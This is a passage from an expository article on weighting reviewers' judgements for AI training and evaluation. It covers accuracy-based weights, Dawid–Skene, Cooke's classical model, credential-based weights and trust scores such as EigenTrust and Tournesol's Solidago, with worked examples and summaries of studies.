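| 2% of questions (independent) | 36 to 1 | 10.7 to 1 | 91% |
| 5% | 15 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 10% (B shares all of A's mistakes) | 8 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 70% |

The label stays the same, but the chance that it is wrong more than triples, from 9 to 30 per cent. If C, D and E had shared mistakes instead, their three votes would carry less weight and the evidence for "agree" would be stronger.

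### Measuring accuracy with gold questions

The last assumption is that the developer knows each reviewer's accuracy. Gold questions measure it directly, but a short test gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose reviewers A to E each answered ten gold questions and got 9, 8, 6, 6 and 6 right. Their average score is 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Five reviewers who all had a true accuracy of 70 per cent would typically differ by as much through luck.

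If the reviewers are in fact equally accurate, setting weights as if the scores were true accuracies lowers the panel's accuracy from 84 per cent under majority vote to 77 per cent, because A's opinion decides nearly every question. With 100 gold questions each, luck would produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points, so the same scores would be good evidence of a real difference.

A perfect score causes a different problem, because p = 1 gives an infinite weight. One remedy is to add one right and one wrong answer to everyone's record, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 21 out of 22. Easy gold questions can still distort the weights. Bazaid and Zubiaga's reviewers, for example, all scored at least 95 per cent on the clear cases. The formula would give a weight of 2.9 for 95 per cent and 4.6 for 99 per cent, so a few slips on easy questions would greatly reduce a reviewer's influence over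 hard ones.

### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

Gold questions are expensive, and many items have no known answer. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that uses only the votes to estimate both the reviewers' accuracy and the right answers. It alternates between the two, using the current estimate of each to update the other.

Suppose the five reviewers have also voted on nine other statements. The developer starts by treating the majority label as right on all ten.

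1. *Estimate accuracy from the labels.* A matches the majority on nine statements, missing only the one about other medicines. B matches on eight, and C, D and E on six each. Their estimated accuracies are therefore 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6.
2. *Estimate the labels from accuracy.* These are the same figures as before, so the odds for the statement about other medicines are again 10.7 to 1, and its label changes to "agree" with a probability of 91 per cent.

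The next round uses these probabilities in place of the majority labels. A's vote on the statement about other medicines now counts as 0.91 of a correct answer instead of as an error. A's estimated accuracy rises to about 0.95 and B's to about 0.89. The average for C, D and E falls to about 0.50, so their votes hardly count. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

This simplified version gives each reviewer a single accuracy figure. In the full model, as Bonagiri and colleagues describe it, each reviewer has a table showing how often they give each answer when each possible answer is right. The model can therefore correct for a reviewer who says yes too easily. It also estimates how common each answer is.

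The method overturned a majority without outside evidence, because A and B had sided with the majority more often on other statements. That is reasonable if majorities are usually right and mistakes are independent. Suppose, however, that four of five nurses learned from an outdated handbook, and 30 of 100 statements depend on a rule that has since changed. The fifth nurse knows the new rule and answers all 100 correctly. Because the four outvote the fifth on those 30 statements, the method initially rates them as 100 per cent accurate and the fifth as 70 per cent accurate, when the reverse is true. Further rounds make this worse, and the method eventually assigns near-certainty to 30 wrong labels. A majority vote would get the same 30 wrong but would record them as 4-to-1 splits.

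The method's benefit also depends on how much reviewers disagree. In Bonagiri and colleagues' simulations, where up to 40 per cent of reviewers were adversarial, Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels more accurately than majority vote, but every method ranked the AI systems correctly more than 98.8 per cent of the time. On real data from 65 reviewers who agreed on only 53 per cent of pairs, Dawid–Skene gave more stable rankings than majority vote. Where agreement was 84 per cent, the two methods gave identical rankings.

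Other models add the difficulty of the item. In GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, the probability that a reviewer is right is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease)).

The log-odds weight is then ability × ease. On a very hard item, ease is close to zero and everyone is nearly guessing. Ease multiplies every reviewer's weight on an item by the same amount, so it affects how confident the developer should be in the answer but not which answer has more support. Accounting for ease also prevents a reviewer from looking weak just because they were given hard items.

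### Experts who give ranges

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model for questions whose answer is a number, such as how many of 1,000 people who follow a chatbot's advice would end up in hospital. Experts state three values for each quantity: one they think it has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and one they think it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. They do the same for test questions, whose answers the organisers know or will learn later. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from an elicitation on food-borne illness, in which experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella (200 did).

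The model scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true values should fall below the low value, 45 per cent between it and the median, 45 per cent between the median and the high value, and 5 per cent above that. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from these shares by chance at least as much as the expert being scored did. The table shows three possible results on 20 test questions, scored with the standard formula.

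| Below the low value | Low value to median | Median to high value | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

Informativeness measures how concentrated an expert's estimates are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over the whole range that the panel considered. It stops experts from earning influence by giving ranges so wide that they can hardly be wrong. The weight is

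weight = calibration × informativeness,

and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get zero. The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

Calibration usually affects an expert's weight much more than informativeness does. An expert with a calibration of 0.62 and an informativeness of 1.5 has a weight of 0.93, while one with a calibration of 0.006 and twice the informativeness has a weight of 0.018. If they are the only two on the panel, the second expert has about 2 per cent of the total weight. Differences in calibration can be much larger on real panels. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

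### Testing the weights on new questions

Cooke and Louis Goossens found that performance weights generally beat equal weights in the 45 commissioned studies completed with the classical model by 2006. Colson and Cooke report the same for 32 of 33 later studies. However, these comparisons scored the panels on the same test questions that had set the weights, and the organisers had usually chosen the cut-off to maximise the panel's score on those questions.

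Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008 and tested it by leaving out one question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Two larger analyses by Lin and Cheng gave conflicting results. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out single questions is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just when the panel has to predict the answer to that question.

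They instead set the weights on 80 per cent of the test questions and scored the panel on the rest, averaging the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. That is strong evidence that measured skill carries over to new questions, although it comes mainly from the model's inventor and his collaborators. Cooke and colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and found that luck could not produce differences between experts as large as the real ones.

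Performance weights beat equal weights on calibration and informativeness combined because they produced narrower forecasts. On calibration alone, equal weights did better on the held-out questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. A developer who mainly needs well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, for example about a rare but serious harm, might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Performance weights also improved point estimates by less than Cooke and colleagues say. The weights reduced prediction error by 39 per cent compared with averaging the experts' medians, not by the reported 65 per cent, which is how much larger the error from averaging medians was. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions, which reduced the error by 32 per cent even with equal weights. On the salmonella question, the average of the medians was 533,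 while combining the distributions gave a figure close to 200 with either equal or performance weights.

In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (October 2026), Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 test questions, then scored their forecasts on 40 new ones. Performance weights with no cut-off had 13 to 19 per cent less error than equal weights. Optimising the cut-off put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, with an effective panel size of 1.2 to 1.5, and the error ranged from 6 per cent lower than with equal weights to 1 per cent higher. Colson and Cooke had found that optimisation helped considerably, but they measured the improvement on the same questions used to choose the cut-off. A developer copying the method should probably not optimise the cut-off.

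Calleo also shows that related test questions can provide less information about an expert's accuracy than the same number of independent ones. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. An unexpected worldwide surge would make an expert wrong about many of them at once. Calleo's main estimate is that the 21 questions were worth about 11 independent ones, though this depends on how one models the relationship between questions. Twenty gold questions about the same drug would also be worth fewer than twenty independent ones.

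Performance weights are also limited because they only change how much each expert's opinion counts, while discussion can change the opinions themselves. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared equal weights, Cooke's weights and a structured discussion with the same experts, who were helping to plan a clinical trial. All three methods beat the individual experts, and discussion did best, though the study covered only one panel.

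### Tests on AI labels and AI panels

Weights can also affect the models that developers train on the labels. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that weighted reviewers by their agreement with one another and with their own earlier answers. A text classifier trained with these weights had an F1 score of 0.740, compared with 0.691 without them. The higher score is evidence that weighting made the labels more predictable, but not necessarily more accurate.

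AI graders are convenient for testing weights because they can rate thousands of items cheaply. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) drew 100 random panels of five AI graders from a pool of ten models. The panels rated news summaries, conversational replies and translations, and Ahn compared each panel's combined scores with human ratings. The table gives the correlations.

| Method | Summaries: 50 / 1,600 | Replies: 50 / 360 | Translations: 50 / 19,725 |
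|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Mean without the extreme ratings | 0.536 / 0.558 | 0.718 / 0.705 | 0.439 / 0.438 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain mean on all three tasks with 50 items, but better with the full datasets. On a five-point scale it has to estimate 20 probabilities for each grader, which is far too many for 50 items. AGORA, Ahn's own method, uses the order of the scale to reduce this to five numbers: four for how the grader uses the scale and one for how sharply the grader's ratings rise with quality. It had the highest correlation in every column, but the gains were small. Discarding the highest and lowest ratings, which requires no reliability estimates, achieved much of the improvement on summaries.

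Ahn also derives how many items a developer needs before learned weights beat the mean. In a simplified version of the model, this number is inversely proportional to the square of how much the graders differ in reliability. If they differ half as much, the developer needs four times as many items. When all graders are equally reliable, weighting does not improve on the mean.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, found the same pattern in models answering multiple-choice questions. They used test questions, as Cooke did, but a simpler score. A model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. A model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9, while one that alternates between 0.9 and 0.01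 scores 0.09. Zheng and Zhang set the weights on a fifth of the questions in each subject and tested them on the rest.

| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Three strong models | Seven mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Majority vote | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| Equal averaging | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| Performance weights | 88.0% | 87.8% |

Weighting the votes of the three strong models by measured accuracy made the majority vote one percentage point more accurate, and made no difference on an easier benchmark. On the mixed panel, weighting added 3.6 points, but only by recovering accuracy lost by including the weaker models. The best single model did slightly better than all seven together.

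Weights helped most when Zheng and Zhang added artificial models designed to fail. With three real models and five that were confidently wrong about economics, majority vote was correct on 72 per cent of economics questions and performance weighting on 89 per cent. The artificial models were easy to detect because they failed in the same way on the test questions as on the others. A grader that does well on the test questions but fails on unfamiliar ones would keep its weight.

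The better weighting method also depended on the number of test questions. With five per subject, giving each model a single weight for all subjects worked better than giving it a separate weight for each (86.5 against 85.9 per cent). With fifty, separate weights worked better (87.4 against 86.8 per cent). Human reviewers may also be better at some topics than others, but a developer needs enough gold questions on each topic to measure the differences.

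Even a well-measured accuracy score may not reveal an important bias. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that a highly accurate AI labeller can distort a study if its errors are correlated with what the study compares. Suppose two systems each write 100 replies, of which 80 are good, and a grader's only mistakes are to pass ten of the first system's bad replies. The grader is 95 per cent accurate, but it passes 90 of the first system's replies and 80 of the second's. If every grader on a panel has the same preference, such as for longer replies, no weighting of their scores will remove it.

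### When equal weights are safer

Unequal weights make sense when the question has a right answer, the reviewers differ substantially in accuracy, and the developer has enough varied gold questions to tell who is better. Equal weights are safer if any of these conditions fails, or if the items change faster than the developer can test reviewers on them. A single weight for each physician would probably achieve little on HealthBench, where physicians' overall strictness explained very little of the variation in the labels.

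When reviewers share a source of error, equal weights still count the same mistake several times, so the developer should instead recruit people with different training or use AI models from different companies. Dawid–Skene is particularly risky in this case if the developer has no gold questions to check its estimates against.

A sensible compromise between equal and full weights is to pull each reviewer's measured accuracy towards the panel's average. One way is to add 20 imaginary gold questions to everyone's record, answered at the average rate of 70 per cent. If A to E answered only ten real ones each, A's accuracy becomes (9 + 14)/30 = 0.77, B's becomes 0.73, and the others' become 0.67. The odds for "agree" fall from 10.7 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, which is a good reason to ask another reviewer. If they had each answered 100 and scored the same percentages, the odds would be 5.6 to 1,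 and the developer could overrule the majority with more confidence.

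## Weighting reviewers by qualifications

An accreditation weight is a weight based on a reviewer's licence, degree, job or other credential. A developer may use credentials as a substitute for accuracy because a licence or degree is easier to look up than accuracy is to measure.

Developers can use a credential in three ways. They can admit only people who hold it, as OpenAI did when it recruited physicians for HealthBench. They can use it to choose which items a reviewer sees, for example by sending questions about drugs to pharmacists and questions about self-harm to psychiatrists. Or they can let everyone judge every item and multiply the votes of credential holders. For this third option, developers must choose a multiplier, and they can't tell from a medical licence whether it should be 1.2 or 5.

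Suppose licensed reviewers count double in the five-reviewer example. C and D then have a weight of 2 and the others have 1, so "disagree" wins by 5 to 2 instead of 3 to 2. The effective panel size falls from 5 to 49/11, or about 4.5. However, C and D scored lower than A and B on the gold questions. If those scores are their true accuracies and their errors are independent, doubling C's and D's votes lowers the panel's accuracy over many questions from 84.7 to 78.0 per cent.

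### The argument for extra weight

The case for an accreditation weight needs three premises:

1. People with the credential know more about the subject than people without it.
2. That knowledge helps them to judge this item.
3. It makes them more accurate by enough to justify the extra weight.
4. Therefore, their votes on this item should count for more.

Premise 3 is demanding because, under the log-odds formula for accuracy weights, a reviewer should get double weight only if their odds of being right are the square of everyone else's.

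| Accuracy of reviewers with weight 1 | Accuracy that justifies weight 2 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

A double weight is therefore a modest claim about experts when the other reviewers are poor, but an extraordinary one when they are good.

### Credentials and measured performance

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether well-regarded experts are more accurate. They ran six workshops for 123 professionals in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on five to ten factual questions from their field. Participants' self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, and colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience.

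These ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the participants discussed the questions and from −0.12 to 0.47 afterwards, where a positive value means that better-regarded people were more accurate. None was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify good judges is to test them.

The advice is sound, but the data are compatible with a weak link between how highly colleagues rate people and how accurate those people are. In nine of the twelve correlations, better-regarded people tended to be more accurate, and the average correlation was about 0.2 in both rounds. No workshop had more than 25 people, which is too few to detect a correlation of that size reliably. The evidence about degrees is also indirect, because the published correlations are between accuracy and colleagues'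 ratings, which were significantly related to qualifications in only two workshops. Still, a correlation of 0.2 would explain about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy, which is too little to justify doubling anyone's vote.

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found something similar among academics. They asked 208 experts to forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 different incentives. Citations, academic rank, field and relevant experience did not correlate with accuracy. As a group, though, the experts did better than the non-experts, who were undergraduates, MBA students and people recruited online.

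The experts' advantage disappeared when the test was ranking the incentives by effectiveness. This matters for AI training because RLHF usually asks people to rank replies rather than rate each one. In the working paper, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) also used signs of effort, confidence and ability to select a group of non-experts, who then outperformed the experts on new forecasts.

Some credentials predict good judgement better than others. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of natural resource management, compared 76 participants and found no clear difference in performance by title, employer or age. But it gives some evidence that the 54 who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated than the 22 who had not. In *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment*, experts with longer careers were better at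 judging the quality of a fruit used in Chinese medicine, while education made no detectable difference. The measure is called accuracy in the paper's text but reproducibility in a caption, so the experienced judges may only have been more consistent.

Burgman and colleagues suggest that experience helps in jobs where people find out whether their judgements were right, but not in others. Weather forecasters improve with practice because they can check each forecast the next day. A doctor who grades chatbots' replies may never learn what happened to the users, so ten years of grading might teach the doctor very little.

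Researchers have also tried weights based on citations or on experts' opinions of one another. In *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang compared such weights with equal and performance-based weights on data from past panels. They describe the results as mixed and conclude that these weights are no alternative to measuring performance.

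Credentials seem better at separating professionals from outsiders than at ranking professionals. That supports using them to choose panel members, but gives much less support to using them to weight members' votes. The gain from further specialisation may also be small. Nakamura and colleagues, PhD students with general training in political science, compared their own labels with those of subject specialists and found no systematic evidence that they disagreed with the specialists more than with one another.

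### Where expertise helps

Experts have a clear advantage in judging whether a reply follows principles they have studied. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three experts and a larger number of crowdworkers judged 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Across 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts' median rating.

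Experts and crowdworkers sometimes disagreed sharply. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has, but one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions. In 48 per cent of the conversations the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way.

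Averaging the crowdworkers' ratings did not bring them up to the experts' level, nor did giving one dataset's raters an hour of training. More crowdworkers or a little training would therefore probably not have closed the gap.

But the experts' knowledge was less useful for judging how recipients would rate a reply. In one dataset, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies they received. On six measures, the crowdworkers agreed with these ratings more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The dataset asked, for instance, how far a reply would make the person feel understood, and that person is surely the best judge of this.

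Kumar and colleagues warn that politeness may have inflated both the crowdworkers' ratings and the recipients'. This could explain the result, because weighted kappa penalises differences in average scores. The crowdworkers might have been as generous as the recipients without being any better at telling which replies had helped. Correlation would test that better. Until then, developers should be wary of assuming that a credential relevant to judging whether a reply follows good practice is also relevant to judging whether it comforted the user.

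A narrower specialty does not guarantee an advantage either. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of specialty on agreement in HealthBench, though their test was weak.

### When the weights decide the winner

Judgements of literary quality can depend heavily on whose votes count. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of 28 readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in writing with those of 516 college-educated general readers. Readers saw pairs of excerpts in the style of a well-known author, one by an MFA-trained writer and one by an AI model, without being told which was which. In one condition the model worked from a prompt with examples, and in the other it had also trained on the author's complete works.

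| Writing quality | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI text, prompt only | 27% | 57% |
| Preferred the AI text, after training | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement (kappa), prompt only | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement (kappa), after training | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The percentages in the first row come from converting the paper's odds ratios. If every reader judged the same number of pairs and counted equally, the prompted AI would win about 56 per cent of the votes. For the two groups to have equal influence, each MFA-trained reader would need a weight of about 18, and the AI would then lose with 42 per cent of the weighted vote. The effective panel size would fall from 544 to about 106.

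The higher agreement among MFA-trained readers does not show which result is right, because people with the same training may have learned the same tastes. But they were not simply loyal to human writers, since they disliked the prompted text partly for its clichés and preferred the AI's writing after it had extra training. A publisher predicting sales might reasonably rely on the general readers, and a writing school on the MFA-trained ones. Publishing a separate result for each group serves both better than choosing a weight that hides the disagreement.

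### Experts on questions of value

On a question of pure value, such as how far a chatbot should question users about their health, there is nothing to measure under premise 3. Doubling the weight of licensed reviewers' votes would only give one profession's values more influence than everyone else's. Members of a profession also disagree about values, as the three psychiatrists who graded chatbots' replies did.

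A defender of expert weights could reply that people's answers to such questions depend on what they expect to happen, and that experts may know of consequences the public does not. For example, someone might vote against asking about other medicines because it seems intrusive, without knowing how dangerous some combinations are.

This is a good reason to tell the public what the experts know, but not yet a reason to give the experts more votes. Suppose pharmacists estimate that asking the question would prevent one dangerous interaction in every 500 conversations, and product researchers estimate that 25 of those 500 users would give up when asked. Both estimates are about matters of fact, so a developer could give more weight to the experts who make them. But being a licensed pharmacist does not help someone decide whether preventing one dangerous interaction is worth losing 25 users.

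The reply is stronger when voters are unlikely to absorb the information. Someone who spends four minutes on a platform may skip a briefing on drug interactions. In that case, experts could first remove options whose consequences almost everyone would reject, and the public could then vote on the rest with equal weights. The experts should publish their reasons, because otherwise they could remove options they merely dislike.

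### Inclusive.AI

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, collected professional and public views on how AI should describe political videos. They interviewed ten US journalists and media professionals for about an hour each, showing them a presidential debate and ChatGPT's interpretation of it. They then recruited 114 generative AI users living in the US to take part in Inclusive.AI, an online platform for discussion and voting.

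The journalists thought the AI's summary was accurate but lifeless, because it left out the speakers' tone, the personal attacks and the background to the debate, and did not tell a story. Sharma and colleagues report that the public cared more about clear facts, objectivity and emotional neutrality. But the two groups' priorities overlapped. Members of the public also complained that the AI had missed the heated arguments, and the journalists said they checked facts against several sources in their own work. The groups also had different tasks, since the interviewers asked the journalists how they would turn the video into a report.

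Members of the public discussed GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 debate, first with an AI model and then in groups. Afterwards, they had 48 hours to vote on four options: keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four voting conditions, which combined two voting methods with two ways of distributing tokens. Participants divided their tokens among the options. In what the study calls weighted voting, each token counted as one vote. In quadratic voting, the number of votes a participant gave an option was the square root of the number of tokens they put on it, so four tokens gave two votes and sixteen gave four. Each extra vote for the same option therefore took more tokens than the last. Either all participants had the same number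 of tokens, or 20 per cent of them held 80 per cent.

Under the 20/80 split, each favoured participant had 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. If everyone put all their tokens on one option, a favoured participant would have 16 times the votes under weighted voting but only four times under quadratic voting. For a group of 30, the effective panel size would be about 9 under weighted voting and 19 under quadratic voting, so quadratic voting offsets much of the inequality but not all of it.

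The table shows the average share of tokens that participants gave to each option. The rows do not quite add up to 100 per cent.

| Voting condition | Keep model | More facts | User feedback | Analyse emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal power | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 power | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal power | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 power | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

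Sharma and colleagues say that voting methods significantly influenced outcomes, but the options ranked in the same order in all four conditions. The largest gap, between 43 and 33 per cent support for more facts, could easily be due to chance with about 30 people per group. Republicans seemed less keen than Democrats on more facts and keener on user feedback, but neither difference was statistically significant.

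They also suggest that the favoured participants narrowed the gap between user feedback and emotional analysis. The table cannot establish this, because it averages how each person divided their own tokens, so someone with 16 times as many tokens counts the same as everyone else. The total votes for each option are needed to see the effect of unequal power.

The evidence about perceptions is stronger. Average satisfaction was similar in all four conditions, ranging from 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5, and was highest with quadratic voting and unequal power. Participants were less worried about unexpected outcomes under quadratic voting and under equal power. Equal power also raised their ratings of political equality by about 0.8 points. Sharma and colleagues asked nine questions about the voting and ten about democracy, so a few significant results could have arisen by chance, but the result for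 political equality was strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers assigned the extra tokens to imitate the influence of early adopters, not to reward credentials, so the study did not test weighting by accreditation. Participants might have been more willing to accept extra votes for journalists, or they might have resented those votes just as much.

The ten journalists did not vote, but their votes could have reversed the result if each had counted double. This rough estimate assumes that all ten would have put everything on analysing emotions, and that every participant had equal power under weighted voting. Across the four conditions, the public's shares add up to about 44 people's worth of support for more facts and 31 for analysing emotions. Ten ordinary votes would have raised support for analysing emotions to 41, still short of 44, but ten double votes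 would have raised it to 51.

### Verification, narrow pools and conflicts of interest

A developer who weights reviewers by credentials has to check them. Many countries publish registers of licensed doctors, but there is no register of people who understand online abuse. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that open platforms for rating AI models are vulnerable to spam and automated votes because they do not verify identities. They propose a testing system with verified contributors. Giving doctors double weight would make such checks more important, because it would give people a reason to pose as doctors.

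Even a genuine credential may be a poor guide to ability. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined the evidence of 11 expert witnesses in an Australian case and found that the evidence of only three included information about how well they could perform their methods. One of the three, a bloodstain analyst, had passed a practical test but conceded after a demonstration in court that some earlier classifications in the case were wrong.

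Credentials also narrow the pool of reviewers, as does the cost of paying experts. Sharma and colleagues found their journalists through personal connections and word of mouth, which tends to produce people who know each other and think alike. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) note in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* that critics say weights based on citations or peer opinion often exclude people from industry. An AI developer would make a similar mistake by favouring professors of medicine over the nurses who answer patients' questions every day.

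Finally, qualified people may have a stake in the result. A doctor has a professional interest in whether chatbots send users to doctors. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, the MFA-trained readers had also written the human excerpts, although they never judged their own and did not know which texts were by AI. Wohnig and colleagues warn that people who create tests may collude with the developers whose models they test. Developers can reduce these risks by hiding which system wrote each reply and asking reviewers to declare their interests.

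Giving some reviewers extra weight makes conflicts of interest more serious. In the five-reviewer example under majority vote, C, D or E alone can change the label by switching sides. If licensed reviewers count double, only C or D can change it alone, so anyone who wanted a particular label would know to approach one of them.

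## Weighting reviewers by trust scores

A platform can also weight reviewers using data from the platform itself, without checking credentials. An endorsement score depends on who vouches for the reviewer, starting from a few members the organisers already trust. A track-record score depends on how closely the reviewer's past judgements matched the final results. People call both trust scores, but a reviewer with influential friends and poor judgement could have a high endorsement score and a low track-record score.

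### Trust passed on by endorsement

The best-known method for endorsement scores is EigenTrust. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, introduced it to stop people spreading fake files on file-sharing networks. An endorsement counts for more if it comes from a highly trusted member. This is similar to PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has good links.

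Suppose a platform has four members. The organisers trust Maria, so all the trust starts with her. Maria endorses Noor and Omar, Noor endorses Omar, Omar endorses Maria, and Pavel endorses Omar. Nobody endorses Pavel. In each round, members divide 80 per cent of their trust equally among the people they endorse, and the other 20 per cent goes back to Maria.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final score |
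|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Noor | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Omar | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Pavel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, Maria passes 0.40 each to Noor and Omar, and 0.20 returns to her. In round 2, she passes 0.08 to each of them, Noor passes 0.32 to Omar, and Omar passes 0.32 to Maria, who also gets the returning 0.20. After more rounds the scores settle. The general rule is

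new score of member i = (1 − a) × (c₁ᵢt₁ + c₂ᵢt₂ + … + cₙᵢtₙ) + a × pᵢ,

where tⱼ is member j's current score, cⱼᵢ is the share of j's endorsements that goes to i, pᵢ is i's share of the starting trust, and a is 0.2 here. Omar finishes above Noor because Noor endorses him as well. Pavel has no trust to pass on, so his endorsement of Omar is worth nothing.

The choice of starting members protects the system from fake accounts. If Pavel opened 96 fake accounts and exchanged endorsements with them, his score and theirs would all stay at zero. If the platform instead spread the starting trust equally over all 100 accounts, Pavel's ring would end up with 97 per cent of the trust, including 43 per cent for Pavel himself. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites a proof that no scoring rule that treats all accounts alike can fully resist fake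 ones.

One careless endorsement can undo this protection. If Noor endorsed Pavel as well as Omar, the ring would collect 29 per cent of the trust, more than Omar's 20 per cent, because trust that enters the ring keeps circulating there. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust copes well with three kinds of coordinated attack but poorly with one that combines two kinds of malicious member. In such an attack, some members could earn real endorsements by behaving well and then pass the trust to others who cheat.

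In EigenTrust, Kamvar and colleagues also assume that members who supply good files will be honest about other members. A developer who uses endorsements to weight labellers must also assume that people can tell who judges well. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, professionals' ratings of one another predicted accuracy poorly, which casts doubt on this second assumption. Endorsements are probably better evidence that an account belongs to a real, cooperative person than that the person is accurate.

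In the five-reviewer example, the trust scores are 0.30 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.20 for C, 0.15 for D and 0.10 for E. "Agree" wins by 0.55 to 0.45, although it lost the majority vote. The effective panel size is 1/0.225, or about 4.4, so the weights are fairly even. But moving slightly more than 0.05 of trust from A to C would reverse the result. If the scores came from endorsements, the label could depend on whether one well-connected member happened to know A or C.

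### How Tournesol limits each person's influence

Tournesol is a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes its scoring system, also called Solidago, which has run on the site since September 2023. By the time of the paper, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos.

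Solidago starts by giving each user a trust score between 0 and 1. Users get full trust if they verify an email address at a domain where it is hard to open many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's. Others need members to vouch for them. A vouch is worth 0.8 times the member's own trust, divided by the sum of 5 and the number of people they vouch for. One vouch from a fully trusted member who vouches for nobody else is worth 0.8 × 1/6 ≈ 0.13, and eight such vouches are enough for full trust. Adding 5 to the divisor means a member's second vouch lowers the value of the first only slightly, so members have little reason to withhold vouches.

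The system then sets voting rights separately for each video. Users with low trust scores wanted some say, so each video has an allowance of extra votes for them, equal to 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of everyone who compared it. If ten fully trusted users and 100 users with no trust compare a video, the allowance is 3, and each of the 100 gets 0.03 of a vote. If only two users with no trust compare it, each gets a full vote. Private comparisons count half, because outsiders cannot check them.

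Next, Solidago turns each user's comparisons into personal scores. Users mark their preference on a slider from −10 to 10, and the system finds the scores that best fit these marks. If two videos' scores differ by 1, the expected mark is about 3 in favour of the higher-scoring one, and if they differ by 5, it is about 8.

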